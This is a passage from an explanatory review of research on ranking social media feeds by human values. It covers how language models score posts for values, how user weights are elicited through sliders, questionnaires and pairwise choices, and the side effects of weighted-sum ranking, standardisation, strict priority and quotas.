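GPT-4o's average correlation with readers was 0.165, even lower than readers' correlation with one another. Epstein and colleagues improved on this in two steps. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed most. This raised its correlation with individual readers to 0.294, about as high as the correlation between one reader and the average of eight or more others.

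The second step adapts the scores to each reader. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. The researchers found that 25 patterns of disagreement accounted for 86% of the variation. They took the most revealing combination from each pattern and turned it into a question. For example, one question asks how strongly the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure, and another asks how strongly it reflects novelty. A separate statistical model for each value then combines a reader's 25 answers with the fine-tuned scores to predict that reader's ratings.

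Personalisation raised the correlation to 0.334. It changed the scores for humility most, by 0.77 points on average, and those for caring and dependability by about 0.66. These are substantial changes on a scale where most scores are close to 0. But about three-quarters of the total improvement over plain GPT-4o came from fine-tuning, which requires nothing from the user. The test used new posts, but the training data could include the same readers' ratings of other posts, so a newcomer who answers the 25 questions might benefit less.

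### A library of 78 values

Alexandria deals with differences in meaning by offering more values to choose from. Kolluri and colleagues combined three general lists from the social sciences (Rokeach's survey of human values, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's dimensions of national culture) with three lists about online media: Stray and colleagues' list for recommender systems, a list of what members of Reddit communities value, and a list of the ways users of the Chinese network Weibo add value to discussions. They then removed values that a classifier did not find in any post and merged values that overlapped.

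| Source | At the start | After removal | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Hofstede | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Stray and colleagues | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Reddit | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

The paper's text gives the starting total as 145.

To find overlaps, Kolluri and colleagues collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds, had a language model label them for all 111 values, and calculated how often each pair of values occurred together. If the correlation reached 0.6, they kept the first value of the pair and dropped the second. For example, they kept "cheerful" and dropped "happiness".

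A correlation of 0.6 is a fairly low threshold for treating two values as one. At that level, one value accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other, and a person can be happy without being cheerful. The correlations also come from the model's own labels, so two distinct values can merge because the model confuses them. Kolluri and colleagues accept that some merged values may be distinct to keep the list short enough for people to use.

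The library covers more requests than any one of the six lists it draws on. In an experiment, some participants had access to only one of these lists, and 84 of their responses named values they could not find. The full library had a match for 55 of these responses. It had no match for some requests about wealth and particular identities, such as queerness.

"More caring" is easy to express with the library, which includes "care, compassion, empathy", "helpful" and "true friendship". "Less status-seeking" is harder because the nearest values are "ambitious", "a sense of accomplishment" and "masculinity", Hofstede's name for a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate their system with an imaginary user who is tired of boasting and demotes "achievement", but none of the library's 78 values has that name.

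The classifier, GPT-4o-mini, is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. It receives only the user's chosen values and their definitions, with no scored examples. For each value, it scores a post 0 if the value is absent or the case is unclear, 1 if the post reflects the value weakly, and 2 if strongly.

The scores depend heavily on how the definitions are worded, and some definitions don't match the names of their values. The library defines "individualism" as the degree to which individuals are integrated into groups, so a model that applied this definition literally would give high scores to posts about belonging. It defines "spam, reposts, bots" as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content", so a user who demotes this value to avoid spam could demote posts that complain about spam.

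Kolluri and colleagues checked the classifier on 12 of the 78 values, two from each source. Five people rated about 30 posts for each value, and the model agreed with their average on whether the value was present in 81.2% of cases. Agreement was 87.1% for "care, compassion, empathy" but 68.8% for "restraint". On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's mean error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for an individual person, though people did better than the model on "restraint" and "diversity".

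The researchers measured the 81.2% accuracy on posts they chose so that the model had given each of its three scores to about a third of them. Values are therefore much more common in this sample than in a feed, and a program that always answered "present" would be right about 70% of the time, by a rough calculation from the paper's other accuracy figures. With 30 posts per value, the result for any one value could also be off by ten percentage points or more. The check shows that the classifier can recognise several very different values, but not how well it recognises the 66 that the researchers did not test.

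### Values that no single post contains

Scoring posts one at a time doesn't work for every value, so Kolluri and colleagues removed some from their library. To stay, a value had to concern the content of a post, be identifiable from one post alone and not depend too much on individual taste. "Control over your recommender" concerns the platform's settings, so no post can express it. "Size of community", from the Reddit list, describes a group of people. "Personal preferences" depends entirely on the reader. They removed 20 of the 29 values on the Reddit list at this stage.

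"Diversity of content" was also dropped, because it is a property of the whole feed. A post opposing a new cycle lane would make a feed more diverse if the other five posts supported the lane, but less diverse if they opposed it, so no fixed score for the post can be right in both cases. Kolluri and colleagues say that supporting such values would require access to all the posts the platform is considering, which a browser extension does not have.

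The library still includes a value called "diversity", but it means appreciation of cultural differences. A user who turns it up will see posts that praise diversity, but those posts may all come from people with similar views.

Accuracy is a borderline case because a classifier that sees only the post can recognise a writer who seems careful about facts but cannot reliably tell whether the facts are true. According to one of the paper's tables, the researchers dropped accuracy because it requires fact-checking beyond the post, but it appears in the final list of 78 values.

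### What a score leaves out

The Schwartz classifier gives a score of 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that reject it. For caring, a bus timetable scores 0, and so does a post that mocks people for cooking dinner for a neighbour. A viewer's request for more caring therefore does nothing to rank the mocking post below the timetable.

A scale with negative numbers would separate the two. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses such a scale, with five steps from "Strongly Opposes" through "Neutral" to "Strongly Aligns", though it applies the scale to language models' answers rather than to social media posts. Epstein and colleagues also cite earlier work on Reddit that detected both whether a post invoked a value and whether it supported or opposed that value. For example, that work found strong opposition to conformity in a community for abolishing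 the monarchy.

The problem may also account for part of the classifier's measured error. At one step in the human ratings, people chose the groups of values most relevant to a post, "either in support of or in opposition to" them, whereas the classifier's instructions count only support.

Both classifiers also ignore who wrote the post. "So proud of our team for putting patients first" may express caring if a nurse wrote it, but mainly a concern for reputation if a hospital chain's press office did. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the author can change how people interpret a post. Knowing the shared history behind a post can too. "Hope Thursday went OK" means little to an outsider, but it could be the most caring post in somebody's feed. Before asking people for ratings, both teams filtered out posts that strangers would struggle to understand, which removed 37% of Epstein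 and colleagues' posts. The published accuracy figures therefore don't cover many of the posts that a classifier would have to score in a real feed.

Language models may also favour Western ideas of how values are expressed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite evidence that popular models tend to reflect values common in Western countries, but they cannot tell whether their own scores have this bias, because no objectively correct scores exist for comparison. Agreement with human raters doesn't rule it out, since all the raters lived in the United States. A model could miss a Japanese expression of humility, for instance, and still agree with them.

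GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, and newer models may apply the definitions more reliably. A better model could also use more information about the author and the conversation around a post. But if every reader gets the same scores, the scores for the football player's post still can't match both the readers who see gratitude in it and those who see success.

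## Obtaining a user's priorities as numbers

Value scores for posts are only half of what a value-based ranking needs. The other half is a weight from the user for each value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues combine the two in a weighted sum, as X does with predicted reactions:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot v = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is the post's score for value *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the user's weight for that value. A request for "more caring, less status-seeking" gives only the signs of the weights, so a designer has to get their sizes from the user, and how the question is asked affects the answer.

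### A questionnaire about life

Psychologists can already measure how strongly a person holds each of Schwartz's 19 values with the Portrait Value Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item briefly describes a person, such as a woman who thinks it is important to look after those close to her. The respondent marks how similar that person is to them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

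Some people agree with almost everything, so a person's score for each value is their average answer on that value minus their average over the whole questionnaire. Suppose the viewer who wants more caring averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire, 5.3 on caring and 3.7 on achievement. Her scores are 1.1 for caring and −0.5 for achievement. Scores can range from −5 to 5.

These scores need to be converted before a system can use them as weights. They always sum to zero, so even somebody who cares strongly about all 19 values will almost certainly get negative scores for some of them. A negative score means only that a value matters less to the person than their other values do on average. If a system used the scores as weights, the negative ones would push posts down the feed. It would then demote achievement for this viewer, although she said that ambitious people were at least a little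 like her.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the top of each person's list. In their first experiment, 141 people filled in the questionnaire. The researchers took each person's four highest values that also occurred in their feed and ranked one feed for each, giving that value a weight of 1 and the other 18 a weight of 0. This method discards most of what the questionnaire measured, including how far the first value scored above the second and which values the person cared little about.

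The questionnaire also asks about life in general, not social media. Of the 141 people, 84 had independence of thought among their four values and 39 had caring, but only eight had wealth and four had power. Perhaps few people value power, or few like to say so. In either case, the answers don't show whether someone who values independent thinking wants to read about it on social media. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the values people hold may differ from those they want in a feed.

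### Nineteen sliders

In a second experiment, the researchers asked 250 American users of X about the feed itself, giving them a panel of 19 sliders, one for each value, that ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each slider had a short definition available beside it, and users could watch their own feed change as they adjusted the settings. Depending on their group, they could move from one to five sliders, or all 19.

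The settings go into the formula as weights. If the viewer sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, two points of achievement cancel one point of caring. A fundraiser's boastful post that scores 4 on both values totals 2, the same as a modest thank-you note that scores 2 for caring and 0 for achievement. She may not agree that the two posts deserve the same place, but the panel has no question about this trade-off.

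This system orders the feed by value scores alone, except for ties. A viewer who moves only the caring slider therefore gets the same feed at 0.25 as at 1, so she can't use the slider to ask for "a little more caring."

People's slider settings agreed only moderately with their questionnaire scores. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between the two averaged 0.39, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. It was positive for 44 of the 47 but statistically significant for only 18, partly because each person supplied just 19 pairs of numbers. People answered the questionnaire shortly before they saw the sliders, so some may have tried to be consistent, which would make the agreement look stronger than it is.

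In a further study, 13 people recruited through university mailing lists thought aloud while they set the sliders, and their comments suggest why the two measures differ. Many had topics in mind. One turned up achievement to get posts about AI, and another turned up responsibility and equality to find research on fairness in computer science. A third valued nature but turned it down because she expected people on Twitter to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Her setting makes sense for Twitter but misrepresents her values. If a system copied it to a feed with better discussions, it would hide posts she wants.

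The workload seems manageable, at least in an experiment. People rated from 1 to 7 how hard they had to work and how mentally demanding the controls were. The average was lowest (1.42) for those who could move a single slider, but no two groups differed significantly. Each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so they could have missed a moderate difference. In written comments, some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while some with fewer disliked having to leave out values important to them.

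Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the panel can hide conflicts between values, such as tradition and independent thinking, because each slider moves independently. Users also can't express conditions with sliders, such as prioritizing caring only in political posts. They need words for that, perhaps in an interview with a language model like the one tested in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026).

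### How the menu affects the weights

Few people would set 78 sliders, so Alexandria, the browser extension by Kolluri and colleagues, suggests five values to start with. To choose them, the researchers turned each value's name and definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then sorted the values into five clusters and picked the value closest to the centre of each cluster: "a world at peace", "education and entertainment", "knowledge, informativeness", "appreciation" and "collectivism". A new user can promote, demote or skip each of these.

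Alexandria then averages the embeddings of the chosen values, counting demoted ones as negative, and suggests the ten remaining values closest to that average. After that, the user can browse the whole library and promote or demote each value with a strength from 0.1 to 1.

This procedure makes a long list usable, but it also steers people. None of the five starting values concerns status, so a viewer who wants less status-seeking has to rely on the later suggestions or look through the library. In an experiment with 257 American users of X, all five starting values were among the eight used most by the 44 people who had the full library. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting values may influence what people explore.

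The other 213 people each had only one of the six lists that make up the library. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust their feed. People with the full library used an average of 48.9% of its values, or about 38, while people with a single list used 34.5% of theirs. The researchers take this as evidence that a large library meets varied needs. They may be right, but 38 values form 703 pairs, and nobody could have weighed many of those trade-offs in ten minutes.

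In separate interviews, ten of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list, but all of them had used the single list first, so practice may partly explain the preference. Many had no particular values in mind before they saw the options. One noticed "obedient" among the options, thought of videos about traditional wives, and realised that she didn't want them, so she was forming a preference as well as reporting one.

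The same value could also get a very different weight on a different menu. The next table gives each value's average weight among people with a single list and among people with the full library, then the shares of the full-library group who promoted and demoted it.

| Value | Weight, single list | Weight, full library | Promoted it | Demoted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding humor | 0.72 | 0.45 | 50.0% | 4.5% |
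| A world at peace | 0.62 | −0.02 | 38.6% | 40.9% |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.07 | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| Collectivism | 0.40 | −0.10 | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| Adherence to norms | 0.06 | −0.30 | 11.4% | 40.9% |

Kolluri and colleagues found significant differences for 18 of the 78 values. Chance alone would produce about four, but 17 of the 18 weights moved closer to zero in the full library, which is hard to attribute to chance. They suggest that people with more options can be more precise. Someone who would have raised the weight on "equality" in a short list might instead choose "broadminded", "tolerance" or "care, compassion, empathy".

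Substitution can explain why people left "equality" unchanged, but not why 29.5% demoted it. Some may have read the label as a topic and demoted arguments about equality, much as the think-aloud participant demoted nature. The average of 0.07 describes hardly anyone because it comes mostly from two groups who wanted opposite things. A platform that used it as a default would serve neither group.

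Overlapping values can together have more influence on a post's ranking than one of them would alone, even if each has a smaller weight. For example, a post about doing a neighbour's shopping might get the top score of 2 for "care, compassion, empathy", "helpful" and "true friendship". With the average weights from the full library (0.30, 0.31 and 0.28), these scores add 1.78 to the post's total. On a list that offered only the first of the three, its average weight was 0.41, which adds 0.82.

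A weight of 0.5 for equality depends on which other values were on the list the user was shown. A system can't safely reuse that weight with a different list, or keep it unchanged after adding values to the original one.

### Ten coins to spend

Unlike sliders, a fixed budget makes people choose between priorities. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), American social media users aged 18 to 24 saw eight posts from different kinds of sources, including trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets, fact-checkers and conspiracy sites. Each participant had to divide exactly ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Putting three coins on a post means wanting roughly 30% of the feed to be similar content, which is clearer than setting a slider to 0.75.

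The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but when they had scrolled through a similar mock feed for a minute, they had not engaged with such sources any more than with others. The study's design partly created this contrast, because the researchers excluded people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour. The final sample was only 20 people.

Coin allocations leave out other information. Users can't give a post fewer than zero coins, so zero may mean indifference or strong dislike. If users spread ten coins over Schwartz's 19 values, at least nine values would get none. In this study, participants gave coins to kinds of posts, so a designer would still have to infer which values were behind their choices. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how users weigh values against one another.

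### Learning weights from choices

People can also judge posts without naming any values. The system shows two posts, asks which one the user would rather see more of, and infers the weights from the answers. The usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (v_i - v_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*P* is the probability that the user prefers post *i* to post *j*. The lists *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* contain the two posts' value scores, and *w* contains the weights to be found. The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the posts' total scores gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

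Suppose the system starts with a weight of 0.5 for caring and −0.25 for achievement. It asks the viewer to choose between the boastful fundraiser, which scores 4 for caring and 4 for achievement, and the thank-you note, which scores 2 and 0. Both posts have a weighted total of 1, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. She picks the thank-you note.

The system adjusts each weight in proportion to its prediction error and how much the posts differed on that value. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for caring changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −0.1 and the weight for achievement by 0.1 × 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −0.2. The new weights are 0.4 and −0.45, which give the thank-you note a 73% chance.

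The viewer would want the weight for achievement to drop. But the weight for caring has dropped too, because the post she rejected was also the more caring one, and we can't tell from a single choice which value decided it. A second question can correct this. If she prefers a post with a caring score of 5 to one with a score of 1, and neither expresses achievement, the weight for caring rises to about 0.47 and the weight for achievement doesn't change.

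Learning weights from a user's choices has an advantage over sliders when the classifier is poor. A user who sets the humility slider to 1 gives full weight to GPT-4o's humility scores, which are barely informative. If the system learns from her choices instead, those scores will not predict what she picks, and with enough answers their weight will end up close to zero.

Like behaviour and survey answers, though, choices don't show the viewer's reason, so the model may attribute a choice to caring when she simply knows Mrs Okafor. The size of the weights also depends on how consistently she answers, so somebody who clicks hastily will get smaller weights than a careful person with the same values. Their size doesn't affect the order if the system ranks by value scores alone, but it does if the system adds those scores to an engagement score. If two posts have the same score for a value, her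 choice between them gives no information about that value's weight. Most posts score 0 on any given value, so random pairs would waste many of her answers.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention learning from choices as an alternative to sliders but did not try it. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for online communities. They modelled which of two Reddit comments would get more net votes in each of 45 communities, using ten Schwartz values and nine features of style, such as humour and politeness, as attributes. To train a detector for each attribute, they had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of it, then applied the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of versions. A further model learned how much weight to give each attribute in each community, and its predictions were 46.6% more accurate than GPT-4o's. The results showed, for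 example, that support communities emphasise empathy and that a community for historians favours long answers.

These weights come from votes and describe communities, not individuals. Li and colleagues consider the use of votes a strength, because people asked directly may give the respectable answer. But a feed that learned from votes would again rely on revealed preferences. It would also need far more data than one person can supply, since the researchers sampled as many as 100,000 pairs from each community. Because the attention weights are all positive and sum to one, they can show how much an attribute matters but not that someone wants less of it.

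### Choosing the next question

A system that questions one person needs to learn as much as possible from each answer. Metric elicitation, a machine learning method, does this by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) developed it to measure how much someone cares about different kinds of error by asking which of two classifiers they prefer. As *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) explains, most work on learning feature weights with Bradley–Terry models instead uses whatever comparisons are available.

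In a feed, the method could estimate a weight by asking the viewer to choose between pairs of posts. Fix the weight for caring at 1 and suppose that the weight for achievement is between −1 and 0. The system again offers the boastful fundraiser (4 for caring, 4 for achievement) and the thank-you note (2 and 0). If the viewer prefers the note, each point of achievement must lower a post's score by more than 0.5, so the weight is between −1 and −0.5. Next, the system replaces the note with a post that scores 1 for caring and 0 for achievement. If she still rejects the fundraiser, the weight is between −1 and −0.75. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to about 0.03.

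That is quick for two values, but 19 values have 18 such exchange rates. Five questions for each would make 90 questions, more than the 57 in the questionnaire. The posts in each pair must also differ in the values being compared and in little else, which rarely happens in a real feed. The rewriting technique in *PrefPalette* could supply suitable pairs, but people would then be answering questions about artificial posts.

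Newer methods narrow the possible values of all the weights at once. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) starts with every possible set of weights for ranking patients. After each choice a person makes, it removes the sets under which the rejected option would have been clearly better. A small tolerance allows for mistaken answers, and people can also say they are indifferent. The weights can't be negative, so a feed would need a modified version to handle a request like "less status-seeking".

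The resulting weights are also easy to test. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) reports a small user study in which ten people answered fifteen more comparisons after the search had finished, without knowing that it had. The researcher then counted how often the inferred priorities predicted their choices. A feed could test weights from sliders or a questionnaire in the same way.

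Setting limits can sometimes reveal what people want faster than comparing options. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) let people set strict and flexible limits on each objective. By the second round, they had come closer to their preferred trade-off than people who compared pairs, though the difference was only just significant. In a feed, a limit might be "at least three caring posts in every twenty", which many people would find easier to judge than a weight of 0.6.

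A few answers also rarely single out one set of weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied a similar procedure to 80 people who had judged answers from language models, using up to eight of each person's comparisons. The procedure gives a range of weights that fit the person's choices, and sometimes none fit. Suppose the viewer prefers the cooking rota to a bus timetable, and a friend's plain exam result to the timetable, but would rather read the timetable than a fundraiser boasting about the total. Her first two choices require positive weights for caring and achievement. The fundraiser's post expresses both, so it must score higher than the timetable, which scores zero. No weighted sum can therefore reproduce all three choices, even though they are reasonable.

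## Combining priorities and post scores into one order

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues both order posts by a weighted sum, from the highest total to the lowest. This is the same rule that could not reproduce that viewer's three choices.

In a hypothetical example, a new user wants to see caring most of all, quite likes hearing about other people's successes, and is tired of food and holidays. He sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and pleasure to −0.5, and leaves the other values at 0. His feed has four posts to rank.

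| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rota to cook for Mrs Okafor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B: a councillor lists her successes this year, including a lunch club for pensioners | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C: friends bake a widower an enormous cake and help him eat it | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| D: a bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights act as exchange rates. For this user, four points of achievement are worth one point of caring, and two points of pleasure cancel one point of caring. The councillor post therefore ranks above the cake post, even though the cake post scores twice as high on caring. The rates are constant, so the sixth point of achievement adds as much as the first, although the steps on a rating scale may not be equal.

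### Effects that nobody asked for

A post can score 0 because its wanted and unwanted values cancel out, or because it has none of either. A post with 3 for caring and 6 for pleasure therefore ties with the bus timetable. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues leave tied posts in the order of the engagement feed. If a user sets only negative weights, no post can score above 0. Posts without the unwanted values then fill the top of the feed, in the order that X chose.

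Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every post's score by that number, so the order doesn't change. Only the ratios between the weights matter. A user who sets all 19 sliders to the maximum of 1 therefore gets the same feed as one who sets them all to 0.25.

Equal weights still produce an order, because they favour posts that express many values at once. With every weight at 1, the councillor and cake posts both score 8 and the rota post scores 5. Something similar seems to happen in real feeds. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared re-ranked feeds with the original ones, the strength of every group of values had risen, by 4.47 on average for self-transcendence and by 1.27 for self-enhancement, as posts full of values displaced posts with few. A fixed budget, like the ten coins in the news study, prevents users from asking for everything, but posts that express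 several of the values they choose still have an advantage.

Adding the same number to every weight, by contrast, can change the order. A designer might do this to remove negative numbers from questionnaire scores. Suppose the designer adds 1 to all of this user's weights, making caring 2, achievement 1.25 and pleasure 0.5. The councillor's list of successes now scores 11.5 and comes first, while the rota and the cake tie on 10, even though the user still prefers caring to achievement by the same margin.

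Related values also count more than once on Schwartz's shorter list. Suppose the user also sets equality and tolerance to 1, and a fifth post, E, scores 2 on each of the three social values. Its total of 6 puts it above the rota post, although it expresses none of the three strongly. The researchers' example post about people shot while carrying white flags would get at least 11 for caring and equality together, so it would top this user's feed even though he asked for kindness in three slightly different ways.

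Splitting one weight among the three values doesn't help. If each gets a third, post E scores 2 and the rota 1.67, so E is still ahead. The councillor overtakes both with 2.17, because the split lowers the weight of every social value relative to achievement. A better remedy is to use only the highest of the three scores. The rota then scores 5, the councillor 3.5 and post E 2. But the rule is no longer a weighted sum of the values, and a post that really is caring, fair-minded and tolerant gets no extra credit for being all three.

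Merging values, as Kolluri and colleagues did, reduces double counting, but many pairs with less overlap remain. Users may add to the double counting by raising the weights of related values together. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that people tended to give high weights to neighbours on Schwartz's circle and to give opposites different weights, but the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.15 between the distance between two values and the product of their weights. Their printed formula gives neighbours a distance of 1 and opposites a distance of −1, which would reverse the finding, so its sign is probably wrong.

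Finally, common values crowd out rare ones. In the slider experiment, each feed showed the top 20 of roughly 210 posts. Suppose 40 of those posts score 5 for pleasure, four score 5 for connection to nature, and the rest score 0 for both. If a user gives both values a weight of 1, the 44 posts tie for 20 places, and she can expect to see about 18 on pleasure and two on nature. That result is correct if equal weights mean that a point of one value is worth a point of the other, but not if she wanted as much nature as pleasure.

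Users can correct some of these effects by trial and error. People in Kolluri and colleagues' experiment re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average in ten minutes. One interviewee saw many political posts after re-ranking, had to work out which of the chosen values had caused this, and got a noticeably different feed after adjusting the settings. Finding the values responsible is easier with five values than with 38.

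### Standardising the scores

A common way to put frequent and rare values on an equal footing is to standardise the scores:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{v_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *v<sub>i,k</sub>* is post *i*'s score for value *k*, and *μ<sub>k</sub>* and *σ<sub>k</sub>* are the average and standard deviation of the scores for that value across the inventory. Subtracting the average changes every post's total by the same amount, so only the division can affect the order. It is equivalent to dividing each weight by *σ<sub>k</sub>*.

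Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for caring and 2 for both achievement and pleasure. The user's effective weights become 1, 0.125 and −0.25. Without the constant, the rota scores 5, the cake 3, the councillor 2.75 and the timetable 0. The cake now ranks above the councillor, which this user would probably welcome.

But the exchange rate he set has changed without his knowledge, and it will change again with the next batch of posts. If he follows more charities, caring scores will vary more, and his weight for caring will shrink. Calculating the standard deviation across all users would keep the rates steadier, but a browser extension doesn't have access to everyone's posts.

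Standardising also inflates low scores for rare values. If one post in a hundred scores 1 for humility and the others score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and that one post stands almost ten standard deviations above the average. A post with the maximum score for pleasure might stand only two or three above. The humility post would easily outrank the pleasure post, even though GPT-4o's humility scores are barely informative. Neither of the two systems standardises its scores, which is probably safer for rare values that the classifier recognises badly.

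### When the most faithful signal should not weigh most

Anyone who ranks items by a weighted sum of scores must decide how much weight to give an unreliable score. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) analyses this problem for sums of predicted behaviours, such as clicks and likes. In its model, two creators compete for one user's attention, and one creator's item is worth more to the user on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item, adds the predictions up with weights, and shows the item with the higher total first. The best weights are those that most often put the more valuable item on top.

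A behaviour's value-faithfulness, *F*, is the average difference between its predictions for the better item and for the worse one. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on all sorts of things they turn out not to value. Predictions also contain random error, with variance *σ²*, which tends to be larger when the platform has little data on a behaviour. Milli and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent, the best weight for behaviour *j* is proportional to

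$$\frac{F_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose a platform has two signals: a predicted survey answer with a faithfulness of 2 and an error variance of 4, and a predicted like with a faithfulness of 1 and an error variance of 1. The formula gives them weights of 0.5 and 1, so the like gets twice the weight of the survey answer although it is half as faithful. These weights put the better item first 84% of the time. Weighting each signal by its faithfulness alone does so 80% of the time, and using either signal alone does so 76% of the time.

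Milli and colleagues tested the idea on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They used the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured how faithful the other five reactions (like, haha, wow, sorry and angry) were by how closely each correlated with it. They estimated the error by repeatedly recalculating the predictions from random samples of the data. They then ranked each month's widely viewed links in 2017 using weights from the month before.

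"Love" and "like" got the most weight when the researchers considered only faithfulness, but "love" and "wow" got the most once they also accounted for error. Links ranked this second way had more total value to users than links ranked by faithfulness alone or by Facebook's own weights, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. They also included less misinformation and came from better sources, although the researchers had not optimised for either. The test re-sorted old data and defined value as resemblance to a "love" reaction, so it supports the formula better than any claim about what Facebook's users wanted.

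The same reasoning applies to value scores. If a user sets humility to 1, the formula would reduce that weight because the scores are so noisy. The feed would be more reliable, but the slider would hardly work. The formula also gives a reason to accept some double counting. Several noisy scores for related values can together reveal what one of them misses, so some weight on dependability might help find caring posts. This depends on the errors being independent, but GPT-4o produces all 19 scores in a single answer. If it misreads a sarcastic post as kind, it will probably misread it as tolerant too.

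Creators also respond to weights. Milli and colleagues cite leaked Facebook documents in which political parties in the EU complained that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. In the model, each of two creators can spend effort on raising the predicted behaviours without improving the item, for example by writing a clickbait title, and some behaviours are harder to manipulate than others. Both creators make the same effort, so the user sees the same order as before and the best weights for her don't change. But the creators have wasted their effort, and they would be better off if the platform put more weight on signals that are hard to fake.

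The conclusion that users lose nothing assumes that the effort is equally hard for both creators and doesn't change the item's value. Neither condition is likely to hold in a feed that rewards caring. A company with a press office can produce warm phrasing more easily than a tired neighbour with a rota to fill, and if everybody adds it, users have to read the extra words.

### Putting one value first

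Some wishes need a different kind of rule. The simplest alternative is strict priority, which sorts posts by the user's most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. With caring first, the order becomes rota, cake, councillor, timetable. The cake moves ahead of the councillor because a higher achievement score can't make up for a lower caring score.

A weighted sum can imitate strict priority only if the weights are far enough apart. Scores run from 0 to 6, so one point of caring outweighs any amount of achievement only if caring's weight is more than six times as large. On the sliders, the largest ratio between two positive weights is 4, so a user can't set strict priority even between two values. To put all 19 in strict order, the largest weight would have to be over a quadrillion times the smallest. In Alexandria, where scores only go up to 2 and weights run from 0.1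 to 1, a weighted sum can put at most three values in strict order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a strictly ranked list but rejected it, because Schwartz argues that all of a person's values together, including those in conflict, represent them better than the top few. Strict priority would also let a one-point lead on caring override everything else the user wants, yet GPT-4o's average error on caring is more than one point, so such a lead is often just an error. Grouping the scores into bands would help. If scores of 4 to 6 all count as "strongly caring", the rota and the cake tie on caring, and the user's dislike of pleasure can break the tie.

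### Asking for a share of the feed

Suppose the user wants mostly caring posts with a few about other people's successes, and his inventory contains thirty posts identical to the rota post and thirty identical to the councillor's. At his present weights, each rota post scores 5 and each councillor post scores 3.5, so a feed of twenty contains only rota posts. If he raises the weight on achievement, the feed stays the same until the weight reaches 0.5, where the two kinds tie. Just above 0.5, the feed contains only councillor posts. No setting reliably gives him fifteen of one and five of the other. Real posts vary more than this, so a real feed would usually be mixed, but the mixture would depend on which posts were in the inventory.

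A quota states the share directly, for example "at least five posts in twenty with 4 or more for achievement". The system can fill the list from the top with the highest-scoring posts until it needs all the remaining places to meet the quota, and then fill those with the best posts that qualify. With a cap, the system skips posts of a certain kind once the list contains enough of them. Both require a threshold, because otherwise a post with a single point for achievement would count. The designer also has to decide where the qualifying posts should go. Five posts in the last five places meet the quota, but a user who stops reading after ten never sees them, so a better rule would require at least one in every four posts.

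Quotas suit the way people arrange a feed by hand. In interviews, Kim and colleagues asked young adults to act as the algorithm for one of three imaginary users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Participants first said which values should guide the feed, then arranged posts from a set of 15 and discarded the ones they didn't want. They said they wanted politically diverse views, and their feeds leaned left overall but mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as evenly as a feed ranked by engagement. The researchers measured this mixture across the top posts, from 0 (all from one side) to 1 (perfectly balanced), so the measure can't be applied to a single post. However, the set of 15 was deliberately balanced, so even a random order would have looked fairly mixed.

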